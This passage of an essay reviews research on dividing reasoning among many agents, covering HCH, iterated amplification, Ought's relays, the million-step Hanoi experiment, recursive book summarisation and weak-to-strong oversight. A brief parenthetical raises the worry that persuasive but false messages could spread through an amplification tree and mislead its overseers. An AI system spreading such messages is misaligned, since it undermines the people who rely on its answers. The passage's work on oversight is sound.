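*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that one agent can imitate any group in the paper's model by taking each member's turn, provided its context is long enough to hold everything. The single agent does the same total computation as the group, up to a constant factor. Dividing the input among a group can therefore save elapsed time and let each member work with a shorter context, but it can't reduce total computation by more than that constant.

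How much time a group saves depends on the task. If ten agents each search a tenth of a list, the one that finds the entry the user wants needs to send only that entry. If they have to work out the effect of 1,000 instructions in a row, each can combine 100 of them into one overall change, and a few more rounds will join the ten results. But to find "the friend of Anna's boss", one agent must find the boss before any agent can look up the friend. In a long chain of such lookups, splitting the facts among more agents makes room for more facts but saves no time, and the number of messages grows with the length of the chain.

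### Long contexts against handoffs

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, put the two costs of a real system into one model. A single agent tends to make more mistakes as its context fills up. A chain of fresh agents avoids this, but each handoff may lose something. If a step fails with probability ε, they define its loss as −ln(1 − ε), which is close to ε when ε is small. Losses then add up over the steps, and

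probability of success = exp(−total loss).

Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. With c tokens in context, a step has a loss of 0.002 + 0.000005c. A fresh agent starts with the instructions and a 300-token summary from its predecessor, and each handoff adds a loss of 0.02. Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them.

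For one agent, step t has a loss of 0.007 + 0.002t, so the total over 100 steps is 0.7 + 10.1 = 10.8. If a new agent takes over after every transaction, the first agent has a loss of 0.009 and each of the other 99 has a loss of 0.0105 plus 0.02 for the handoff, for a total of 3.03. If each agent handles five transactions, the first agent has a loss of 0.065 and each of the other 19 has a loss of 0.0725 plus 0.02 for the handoff, for a total of 1.82. The formula gives the success rates from these totals.

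| Transactions | One agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16% |

Single-step agents overtake one agent at 22 steps. At 21 steps, their total loss is still slightly higher, at 0.619 against 0.609. Let λ be the extra loss per token of context, k the tokens added per step, s the length of the summary, and h the handoff loss. Single-step agents win once the number of steps L satisfies

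L > 2(h + λs) / (λk),

which is 21.5 for the ledger. Five-step agents do better because they pay for a fifth as many handoffs. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), or 4.5 here.

If accuracy doesn't depend on context length, dividing the ledger only adds handoff losses. With a constant loss of 0.002 per step, one agent completes 82 per cent of 100-step ledgers, while agents that each handle one step complete 11 per cent. The theorems favouring a single agent correspond to this case. Anchan and Sen reach the same conclusion by adding up losses, though they consider the match with the delegated-network theorem only an analogy. Tang and colleagues' result corresponds to a different case, in which context length again has no effect but extra independent attempts carry no penalty.

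In this calculation, a single agent that clears its context every five transactions and continues from its own summary has exactly the same losses. An orchestrator's advantage in that situation comes from managing context, and a developer could get it without subagents. Handoffs also have to be extremely reliable on very long tasks. Even if no step fails, a handoff loss of 0.02 limits the success rate over 1,000 single-step agents to about two in a billion. Researchers who completed a million-step puzzle avoided this by passing on the complete puzzle state instead of a summary.

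### A measured ledger

Anchan and Sen tested the model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The agent had to keep an exact running balance for generated ledgers. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment and identified it only by number, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or in a handoff note. One system used a single growing conversation. The other started a new agent every five transactions and gave it a note from the previous agent. Both systems processed the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths.

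In the single-agent runs, the failure rate per step rose from 2.7 per cent with fewer than 2,000 tokens in context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. In separate runs, Anchan and Sen estimated the handoff loss at 0.036. They used these two measurements to predict how often each system would complete a ledger with every scored step right and the balance carried forward correctly. They left out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

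| Transactions | One agent: predicted | One agent: observed | Five-step agents: predicted | Five-step agents: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The model correctly predicted the winner at all three lengths, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. But it predicted a crossover at about 10 transactions, and the shortest ledgers had 20, so the test didn't check where the crossover occurs. The estimate of the handoff loss was also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.18. Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs were complete, so the close fit is less impressive than if they had fixed the forecast in advance.

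The budgets were only partly equal. Both systems had the same token limit for each step, but the chain also wrote notes. The chain generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent at 20 transactions and about the same number at 100, where it also did better. At 100 transactions, the single agent processed ten times as much input as the chain because it reread its growing conversation at every step.

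The effect of a long context depends on the task and on what counts as a failure. In a pilot with the same model, Anchan and Sen put irrelevant text before short arithmetic problems. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, from 5.5 per cent with 107 tokens in context to 6 per cent with about 63,000. But the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5 per cent, though most of those responses still had the right number. These results may be a strong reason to divide the work if another program has to read the answer line, but they are no reason to do so if only the arithmetic matters.

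### Copies that make the same mistakes

Extra attempts help less when all the copies tend to go wrong together. Suppose N copies each estimate the cost of the tunnel. Their errors have variance v, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors has N terms of size v and N(N − 1) terms of size ρv. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N).

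As N grows, the second part shrinks toward zero and the first part stays the same. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 100 million and ρ is 0.3. The average of ten estimates is then typically off by 61 million, and the average of 100 by 55 million. Adding more copies would not reduce the error below about 55 million, which is roughly what three or four independent estimators would achieve. If the errors were independent, the average of 100 estimates would typically be off by only 10 million.

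Voting has a similar limit. Anchan and Sen consider a model that fails on 5.5 per cent of steps, with a correlation of 0.12 between copies. In their simplest version, all the copies share one outcome with probability 0.12 and otherwise succeed or fail independently. A majority vote then fails on 1.4 per cent of steps with three copies and 0.8 per cent with five. With any number of copies, it fails on at least 0.12 × 5.5 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent. Other patterns of shared failure with the same correlation could raise this limit to as much as 3.1 per cent.

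The limit also affects equal-budget comparisons. If a single agent could get its error rate down to 0.5 per cent by thinking for long enough, then with a large enough budget it would be more accurate than votes that can't get below 0.7 per cent. If its error rate levels off at 4 per cent, a large vote would be more accurate under any of these patterns.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that when identical agents vote, the gain from each additional agent quickly falls towards zero. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a small pilot to estimate how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. Some teams have a hard limit on what extra agents can add, while others keep gaining from them.

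Copies of one person would share errors too. If Hugh tends to underestimate the cost of tunnels, another Hugh who checks the figure may make the same mistake. HCH doesn't rely mainly on voting, and different subquestions may expose different weaknesses. A copy with a fresh question might also notice something that another missed for lack of time. But a belief that Hugh would keep however the question reached him can affect every level of the tree. More copies won't remove that belief, which is an error if HCH is meant to produce correct answers, but part of the definition if HCH is meant to define Hugh's considered judgement.

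### Nodes that cannot read everything

In Liu, Kong and Pei's analysis (*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, 2026), a tree of agents is worth building only because it gets around the limit on how much one agent can read. If one agent could read every report, sending them all to that agent would preserve the most information. But an agent with room for 128,000 tokens can read at most 128 reports of 1,000 tokens each. If each of those reports summarises 128 others, the tree covers 16,384 workers.

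Liu and colleagues also prove that deep trees can either strengthen a weak signal or destroy it. In their model, many workers answer the same yes-or-no question, and each node above them reports the majority of the answers it receives. Suppose each worker is right 55 per cent of the time, errors are independent, and every node receives three answers. Accuracy then rises from level to level towards 94 per cent if one message in ten arrives reversed, but falls towards 50 per cent if one in five does. The boundary is one in six. These figures don't apply directly to HCH, which gives its copies different subquestions, but they show that a small change in message reliability can determine whether extra levels help.

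The theorems that favour one agent compare a group with a reader who can use all of the group's evidence. Ought's tree of 10,101 fifteen-minute sessions has no such reader. The person at the top could not get through 2,500 hours of work in 15 minutes, and amplification is meant for problems where nobody else could take in all the work either. Someone who could read and understand all of it may well do better, but this doesn't refute HCH. The theorems' point that messages can lose information still applies, because every short answer in the tree can leave out something that a person higher up needed.

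Anchan and Sen's model doesn't establish HCH's claim either. For a person who has to stop after 15 minutes, the loss on a longer task is effectively infinite, so a tree with any chance of success beats that person alone, even if it fails almost every time. In the ledger test, every agent understood every kind of transaction, so the result isn't evidence about whether a group can do what none of its members understands.

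*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) contains the closest formal result to HCH. It studies a model that can call itself on subproblems. Each call gets a fresh context, returns only its answer, and can make calls of its own. Yang and colleagues prove that with contexts of length proportional to S, such a model can solve any problem that a standard computer can solve in time exponential in S. A model that keeps all its reasoning in one sequence would need an exponentially longer context. Periodically summarizing that reasoning doesn't completely close the gap, as long as the recursive model's calls can nest deeply.

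The proof breaks a long computation into questions about its individual steps. Each context has to hold the problem and a note of which step and which part of the computer's memory the question concerns. Numbering a million steps takes about 20 binary digits and numbering a trillion takes about 40, so very small contexts can support very long computations. However, the calls may have to nest exponentially deep, and they may repeat the same work many times unless the system stores earlier answers.

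Two features of this theorem limit what it implies for HCH. First, each context must be long enough to hold everything the call needs to read. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion alone can't find a fact in an input too long to fit in any call's context. Christiano's random function, which nobody can evaluate without hearing the whole string, poses the same kind of obstacle. Second, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable model exists. In the proof, that model carries out a procedure that already solves the problem, much like Ought's workers who each perform one step of a Turing machine. Yudkowsky's one-day mathematicians would have to invent the procedure themselves.

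## Experiments in which no worker can do the whole task

In the autumn of 2018, Ought asked volunteers to solve programming problems in turns too short for any one of them to finish a problem alone. Later experiments limited language models in a similar way by letting each call make only one move in a very long puzzle. These tests come closer to amplification than ordinary orchestrators do, because their workers were limited. But the limits differed between tests, and in the most successful one, someone other than the workers had already worked out how to divide the task.

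### Ten minutes per programmer

Ought took its problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that each call for a short program. One is to count the ways to write one hundred as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the relay, the first player saw only the problem, wrote notes in a shared document and started a program in a shared editor. After ten minutes a new player took over both. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

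The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for 48 hours in total over 288 turns, an average of about seven turns and 72 minutes per problem. One person given 72 minutes per problem would probably have solved many of them. Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone. It had made no rigorous comparison, and players might have improved with practice.

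In three relay attempts at a problem called Prize Strings, players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. The longest chain, on Pandigital Step Numbers, ran to 41 players and nearly seven hours. Its players made substantial progress, but one line of their program handled the first digit of a number wrongly. Nobody found the mistake, and by then the program was hard to check in ten minutes.

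A participant later described opening some documents that contained ten pages of earlier attempts and no clear next step, and spending the whole turn reading them. The participant made the most progress when a predecessor had set out a small job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. That job could be done in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, which is how factored cognition is supposed to work.

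The AI safety researcher John Wentworth heard a bleaker story from another participant, in which players spent their turns catching up and repeating each other's work until someone, supposedly usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's own account, but Ought mentioned no such solver, and the Prize Strings relays don't fit the description. If a lone solver did produce some of the four successes, those successes are not evidence for factored cognition, because one person did the whole task.

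### What seven turns can show

The players were short of time, but they all knew how to program, and each could read the full problem and everything written so far. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes the relay as a short exploratory project to see how people divide problems when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers. A string of successes would have shown that people can together finish a task that none of them has time to finish alone, but not that they can assemble an understanding that none of them has.

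The failures are weak evidence because the chains were short. Buck Shlegeris, who invented the game, had suggested the problem of finding the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He was 75 per cent confident that he could solve it alone in five hours. Before anyone had played, another AI safety researcher, Rohin Shah, guessed that a relay would be more than fifty times slower, taking over 250 hours, or 1,500 turns. That is five times as many turns as Ought's volunteers took on all 40 problems. Shah suspected that even this might not be enough unless some player could solve the problem outright. He was more hopeful about problems that take one person 45 minutes, and admitted that he was not properly imagining the strategies players might develop.

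HCH puts no limit on the number of copies, so a fiftyfold slowdown would be acceptable, but a problem that no number of turns could solve would be an obstruction in Christiano's sense. Seven turns per problem are too few to tell a slowdown from an obstruction. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said it had not been very informative about the larger question, because he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were responsible for the poor results.

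Ought moved on to trees in 2019, with software that showed each participant one subquestion and hid the rest. Participants now evaluated work by experts instead of producing answers. More than 60 people took part, working over 150 hours a week in total, and a judge could read only 650 characters. In one experiment, participants checked arguments one step at a time. They caught some bad arguments by finding an implausible step, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Errors accumulate across steps. If each judgement is right 80 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all five steps of an argument are judged correctly only 33 per cent of the time. Ought expected larger trees, better guidelines and kinds of evidence beyond direct quotation to help.

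### The argument from companies

Wentworth thought the outcome of the relay was predictable. In a 2022 post he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that ordinary companies provide far more evidence about dividing mental work than any experiment could. In his experience, a product designer who can also program does much better than a designer and an engineer working together. Businesses would profit greatly from closing such gaps, but they have found no general way to do it. Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line. But if division is the main strategy for aligning AI, every subproblem has to be divided, and a single one that people can't divide may ruin the result. He described the post as a deliberately one-sided rant, harsher than his considered view.

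A commenter who had worked on engineering teams said that ten people can design a better device than any one of them, but that they have to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlaps heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is a different algorithm, and someone has to know about both to see it. The commenter was sure that a hundred people, each spending a tenth of the time, could not replace those ten. The tunnel in the transit example has the same problem, since its cost and its benefit to the shopping street appear in different branches.

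Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, replied that employees have different interests, while members of HCH would share theirs. Most economic theories of why organisations are inefficient depend on that difference. Wentworth answered that people who share a goal still have to find out what is worth doing, and that he had seen plenty of coordination problems in start-ups of about 20 people who broadly wanted the same thing. Someone else described a group house early in the Covid pandemic whose residents trusted each other but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then began charging one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection, and most of the negotiating stopped.

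Dai pointed out that HCH has unlimited free labour, so it can use slow and detailed coordination. This is a good answer to the group house case, where the problem was the time spent, but a weaker answer to the laser case, where more workers don't help unless one of them sees both facts.

Shah added that copies can practise new procedures, and that a model filling every position has to learn each one only once, while a company has to teach it to every employee. Wentworth agreed, and said supporters of amplification should then prioritise testing such procedures on people. Shah also argued that amplification could reach sizes no company approaches. With two subquestions per question, a hundred rounds approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. Wentworth replied that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah agreed that size is a reason for optimism only if larger groups do at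 least slightly better than smaller ones at every scale. The argument from size therefore assumes that repeated rounds keep adding ability, so it can't be used to support that claim.

Both men also imagined teams made up of copies of themselves. Shah expected his team to do far better than he would alone. Wentworth thought his would do fine, mainly because it wouldn't use many of the copies.

Companies are poor evidence that trees of very limited workers can succeed. One commenter observed that start-ups that sell for over $100 million nearly always have more than a hundred employees. Wentworth replied that this doesn't show that a group can succeed without any one person doing a large share of the thinking. Employees have years to learn their subject and can talk to anyone in the building. If they still need overlapping knowledge, workers with 15 minutes each presumably need it too, and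 have less chance to acquire it. On the other hand, copies of one person start with an enormous overlap. They share a vocabulary, an education and a sense of what matters, so what they have to explain to each other is mainly the particular problem. Neither companies nor relays among strangers show how much that would help. (Wentworth also feared that persuasive messages would spread through the tree whether or not they were true, which concerns the conduct of the whole tree more than its ability.)

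### A million moves

A more basic difficulty, which Ought noted in its taxonomy, is that the more calls a system makes to workers, the more likely it is that at least one goes wrong. Amplification therefore has to increase reliability along with ability. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed how to do this for one puzzle.

The Towers of Hanoi puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In Meyerson and colleagues' experiment, each call to a language model received the rules, a method of solution, the current position and the previous move. It returned one move and the resulting position, and a new call continued from that position.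 They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. At that rate, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is effectively zero.

Several copies therefore answered at every step. The system counts identical answers as votes and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the move is settled if the first three answers match. If the third differs from the first two, the score is 2–1 and voting continues, perhaps until 4–1.

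Suppose each copy is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong copies give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap right and wrong throughout. The result is a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second. This holds for every such pair, so

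probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.999, the odds in favour of a single answer are 999 to 1. Requiring a lead of three raises them to 999³ to 1, or about 997 million to 1.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 998,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in 997 million | 99.9% |

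Requiring a lead of three takes little more than three valid answers per step, or about 3.15 million for the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer puzzle needs only slightly longer votes. If a copy gets one move in a hundred wrong, voting with a lead of four still completes the million moves 99 per cent of the time.

Voting works so well here because the pieces are tiny. Votes count together only when copies give exactly the same answer. Even if its error rate did not rise with the length of its answer, a copy asked for 10,000 moves at once would get them all right in only about one attempt in 22,000, so a correct answer would rarely get a second vote.

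The formula also assumes that errors at a given step are independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 random steps, gpt-4.1-mini never got the same step wrong both times. But over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. One step still took 18 rounds of voting, but the complete run contained no errors.

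### Who supplied the method

Every call in that run received a method that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks. A standard method of this kind alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. A worker can follow it without planning ahead or knowing whether the puzzle is nearly finished.

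The run therefore resembles Ought's experiments in which each worker performs one step of a program that someone else wrote. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the method because they wanted to test how reliably models carry out instructions, separately from whether the models can discover a solution. They also assumed that someone had already defined what counts as a step.

The group did something no member could do alone, since single models go wrong on this puzzle after at most a few hundred moves. Its members could still understand everything it did, and language models most often suggest the same method when they aren't given one. The run is strong evidence that a group can be vastly more reliable than its members, which matters for amplification because a deep tree of unreliable workers would be useless. It leaves open whether Yudkowsky's one-day mathematicians could invent an algorithm.

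Meyerson and colleagues also tried a more general system that decides for itself how to divide a problem. Some agents propose ways to split a task into two simpler ones, along with a rule for combining the answers. Others vote on the proposals, and the process repeats until the pieces are small enough to solve directly. Early results on multiplying large numbers were promising. This system is much closer to HCH, though the models' training data surely included the usual methods of long multiplication.

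### Steps that most copies get wrong

Towers of Hanoi suits voting because all its moves are about equally easy. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried the same approach on Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces have to swap places on a single row of squares. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so n = 13 needs only 195. Every prompt again included the solution method.

OpenAI's o4-mini made almost no errors on most moves, but once n reached 12, it was wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those moves more likely. If a copy is right 40 per cent of the time and the others agree on one wrong answer, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right move a 23 per cent chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten gives it less than 2 per cent. A single wrong move ruins the solution, because later workers see only the current position and cannot tell that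 it is wrong. With single moves and voting, o4-mini completed 76 per cent of puzzles at n = 11 and 16 per cent at n = 12, and it failed at n = 13.

Pushkin and Abbé fixed this by showing some workers a little more. When copies disagree about a move, the system asks for predictions of eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote on the disputed move based on those predictions. A model that continues from its own mistake may run into a contradiction and correct itself. Success rates rose to 100 per cent at n = 11, 56 per cent at n = 12 and 76 per cent at n = 13.

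Dividing a task into smaller pieces therefore does not always improve results, even when the division is correct and every worker has the method. The stronger GPT-5.2 sometimes did better on large puzzles when it could make any number of moves before restarting. After one correct move, it tended to get right the moves that it got wrong when it had to start with them.

Different models also failed on largely different moves, so a mixed group might get past a step that every copy of a single model gets wrong. HCH has no such remedy for mistakes that every copy of Hugh makes.

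### Small models against larger ones

Amplification would look more promising if groups of weak models regularly beat a single stronger one. The Hanoi run is one case, because single calls to the strongest models of the time could not finish the puzzle. Cognizant, whose laboratory did the run, reports that small models such as gpt-4.1-mini gave the best reliability for their price. But people had divided the task in advance into pieces a small model could handle.

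In Google Labs' *Mixture of Mixture of Agents*, an orchestrator model splits a software project into phases and assigns each one to a pair of agents instructed to play different roles, such as a cautious developer and an inventive one. Each pair argues until both agents agree that the work is done. Each phase has its own context, so no pair sees the whole history. Google Labs found that the system, running on its smaller Gemini Flash models, often produced better results than a simple agent running on the larger Gemini Pro.

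That is the right kind of comparison, but the small models had help. The orchestrator has instructions to consult an "expert", which runs on the larger model, before it starts, and the agents that validate the finished work consult one too. People also wrote the roles and the rules for reviewing work. The system makes at least seven calls even when one would have been enough, so its advantage may come from repeated checking. Google Labs gives no scores, and measuring how much dividing the task contributed would require an equal-budget comparison without the expert.

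Who divides the task can matter more than how many workers there are. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues, in which six automated multi-agent systems mostly lost to simply sampling one model several times and taking the most common answer. The automated systems also failed on a task that required a lot of reading, while a division designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score on it from 57.0 to 96.5. GPT-5 is a strong model, so this doesn't test weak workers. But HCH expects its workers to divide tasks well themselves, and here the automated divisions fell short of the expert's.

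### From failed relays to trees of models

The failure of Ought's relays is poor evidence that present-day orchestrators, with their trees of language models, will fail too, though some people draw that conclusion. The players struggled mainly because reading the notes took up most of their ten minutes. A model with a 128,000-token context can read ten pages of notes and a short program and still have most of that context free. Developers can also give every copy the same format for notes and improve it over thousands of runs, whereas Ought's volunteers were mostly new to the format and then left.

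Other difficulties do carry over from people to models. Any worker in a chain can inherit a mistake like the faulty line that survived 41 programmers, and models inherit mistakes in the same way when each accepts the position it receives without checking it. People and models both do better when someone has defined a small job with a clear result. The researchers defined those jobs for the models in the two puzzle experiments, but the players in the relay had to define their own and often didn't.

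The relays bear more directly on HCH and on the version of amplification that starts by imitating people who work for a few minutes at a time. If people can't make progress in such short turns, a model that imitates them won't either. But ten minutes may have been too short. Shah said that he would have been significantly more optimistic with 30 minutes per person, even on harder problems, because a worker needs time left over after understanding the question. An experiment could vary the length of the turn while keeping the total time fixed, and use teams that have practised together. If success rose steeply between ten minutes and an hour, Ought's volunteers failed mainly because catching up took too much of their time. If teams with long turns and hundreds of workers still got stuck on problems that one person could solve in a week, that would support Wentworth's view much better than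 four successes in 40 short relays do.

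## Experiments that use divided work to train or oversee a model

A group of limited workers can solve a million-step puzzle without getting better at the next one. Iterated amplification also requires a model to learn from the group's answers and keep improving over many rounds, all without an answer key. Christiano and colleagues tried this on small puzzles in 2018, and later projects have tried parts of it with human readers and much larger models.

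### Five puzzles and a hand-written expert

In the 2018 experiments, a short program took the place of H, the human expert who trains the model X. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. H answered sample questions with X's help, and the system recorded every subquestion and final answer that H produced.
2. A second model, H′, trained on these records to imitate H.
3. H′ answered many more questions with X's help.
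4. X trained on the answers that H′ had produced.

None of these steps used the correct answer to a sampled question. H could look up single facts about a puzzle, such as whether an arrow joins two points, and these lookups were always right. All other help came from X.

| Puzzle | Question | How H divides it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does a number end up after k moves? | Make half the moves, then the other half, plus one more if k is odd | 7,000 |
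| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined by other variables? | Look up the definition, then ask for the values it uses | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster containing this point? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all strings that fit a pattern with gaps? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
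| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

Permutation powering is the easiest to follow. For example, a rule for eight numbers might send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 7, 7 to 5, 5 to 3, 3 to 8, 8 to 6, and 6 to 1. To find where 1 ends up after five moves, H asks X where 1 goes in two moves (to 2) and where 2 goes in two moves (to 5). H then looks up one more move, from 5 to 3.

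At first X can't help H′, but questions about two or three moves need only lookups, so X learns those first. H′ can then use X to answer questions about four to seven moves, and X learns those too. Further doublings take X to 15, 31 and finally 63 moves.

The error rate also roughly doubles with each level. Suppose X answers questions about two or three moves correctly 99 per cent of the time, and each later level copies its training answers perfectly. Every answer depends on two answers from the level below, so if errors are independent, accuracy at the fifth level would be 0.99¹⁶, or about 85 per cent. The lower levels therefore have to become almost perfect before the top level can be reliable.

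Shortest path differs in that its subquestions aren't always smaller than the original question. To find the first point on a route, H asks X that same question, gets an alternative from X or picks a neighbouring point at random, and keeps whichever point seems closer to the destination. X improves because comparing two suggestions is easier than producing the best one. Search improves AlphaZero's moves in a similar way, but X has no wins and losses to learn from.

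Christiano and colleagues compared X with a model trained on correct answers. X learned all five puzzles almost as quickly, although each question took about twice as much computation. Training on correct answers required tens of millions of examples, while the expert in the amplification runs answered between 6,000 and 24,000 calls. At a minute each, 24,000 calls would take a person 400 hours, and ten million labelled examples would take more than 80 years of full-time work.

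Repeated rounds did keep adding ability here. With a few lookups and no helper, H could manage only two or three moves, but X ended up handling 63. X also did well when checked against correct answers it had never trained on, which is what an overseer without an answer key needs to achieve. But Christiano and colleagues had hand-coded H's method of dividing questions, and for permutation powering that method guarantees a correct answer whenever the subanswers are correct. They said that the experiments don't show whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messier divisions that people would use. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up often enough for X to learn it, whereas someone comparing transit designs has no guaranteed method and no list of the subquestions that will matter.

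### Summarising books without reading them

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), by an OpenAI team that included Christiano, used people instead of the hand-written expert and novels instead of the puzzles. The team trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books averaging more than 100,000 words. The models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so a program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each one. It then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated the process until one summary covered the book. The model also received earlier summaries from the same level, which gave it some context from earlier in the story.

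People supervised the model one summary at a time. They first wrote examples for it to imitate, and later compared pairs of its summaries. A second model learned to predict their choices and supplied the reward for further training. A labeller needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, which together took more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. The project's labelling time was enough for about 100,000 small judgements, but would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

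Wu and colleagues tested whether the small judgements had produced good summaries of whole books, using 40 popular books from 2020 that the model could not have seen. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 out of 7 on just over 5 per cent of its summaries and 5 out of 7 on just over 15 per cent. People's summaries were much better on average, and many of the model's read like lists of events.

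The ratings for whole books were lower than those for any single task in the tree. Labellers judged each summary only against the text directly below it in the tree, so they could approve a faithful summary of a mistaken one. In *Pride and Prejudice*, one character asks for another's hand for a dance, but the model, working from a short passage, summarised this as a proposal of marriage. A labeller judging the next level up would have seen only the proposal. Wu and colleagues considered letting labellers consult the original text, but their models' short contexts made this impractical. They also expected trouble with details that become important only later, as in a mystery, and with themes made up of hints too small for any chapter summary to mention.

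The project gives the best evidence here that people can train a model on a task without doing the whole task themselves, though the labellers were limited only by time, since any of them could have understood the book by reading it. The project gives weaker evidence that repeated rounds keep adding ability. Training on one small branch of the tree worked about as well as training on all of it, and the last large model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues suggested several causes, including poor input summaries and too little tuning, and could not rule out a bug. They also left out distillation, so no model learned to go directly from a book to its summary.

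Two hundred passages of 600 tokens total 120,000 tokens, which would just fit into one 128,000-token context. A current model therefore needs the tree much less than GPT-3 did, but the person judging the summary still needs 12 hours to read the book.

### Gains that slow down

More recent experiments have repeated the training step many times, though without dividing the work. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on selected solutions from its earlier versions. After five generations, the model solved more than twice as many planning problems as at the start and found much longer plans. However, the selection acts as a hidden reward, so if users do the selecting, developers may not know what the training rewards.

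A model can improve in this way without learning to solve anything new. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, investigated this by asking the same small model to write short programs that transform text. The model saw two examples of each transformation, and an exact checker tested each program on further examples. Strozzi then trained the model on its own correct programs and repeated the process.

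On the easier problems in one run, the share the model could solve within eight attempts rose by 6.4 percentage points in the first round and 2.3 in the second. Across four runs, gains slowed as fewer unsolved problems remained. The trained model beat the original when each had eight attempts per problem, but the original did better in all four runs when each had 64. Strozzi concluded that training had made the model better at producing solutions it could already find with enough attempts. Strozzi calls this "amplification", in a different sense from Christiano's. Strozzi also cites ProRL, a longer reinforcement learning experiment that reported solutions to problems the original model could not solve in any number of attempts.

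Strozzi's loop trains on single attempts that pass a check, while iterated amplification trains on answers assembled from several calls. As in the multiplication example, assembled answers may teach the model something that sampling wouldn't, so the slowing gains are only indirect evidence against amplification. But they suggest that experimenters should give the original model many more attempts before concluding that the training rounds added new ability.

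Repeated training can also make the teacher worse. *ReSAIL* (2026) examines a method in which a model that has extra information only during training teaches itself to act without it. After each cycle, the updated model becomes both teacher and student, but the training doesn't explicitly preserve its ability to use the extra information, so the next cycle may have a worse teacher. In iterated amplification, X is similarly both the learner and H's helper. If it gets better at answering directly but worse at helping H, it could stop improving for the same reason.

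### Weak judges of strong answers

Another group of experiments omits the repeated rounds and asks how useful a weak overseer's judgements are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong models from the GPT-4 family on labels from much weaker ones. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model recovered:

(score with weak labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

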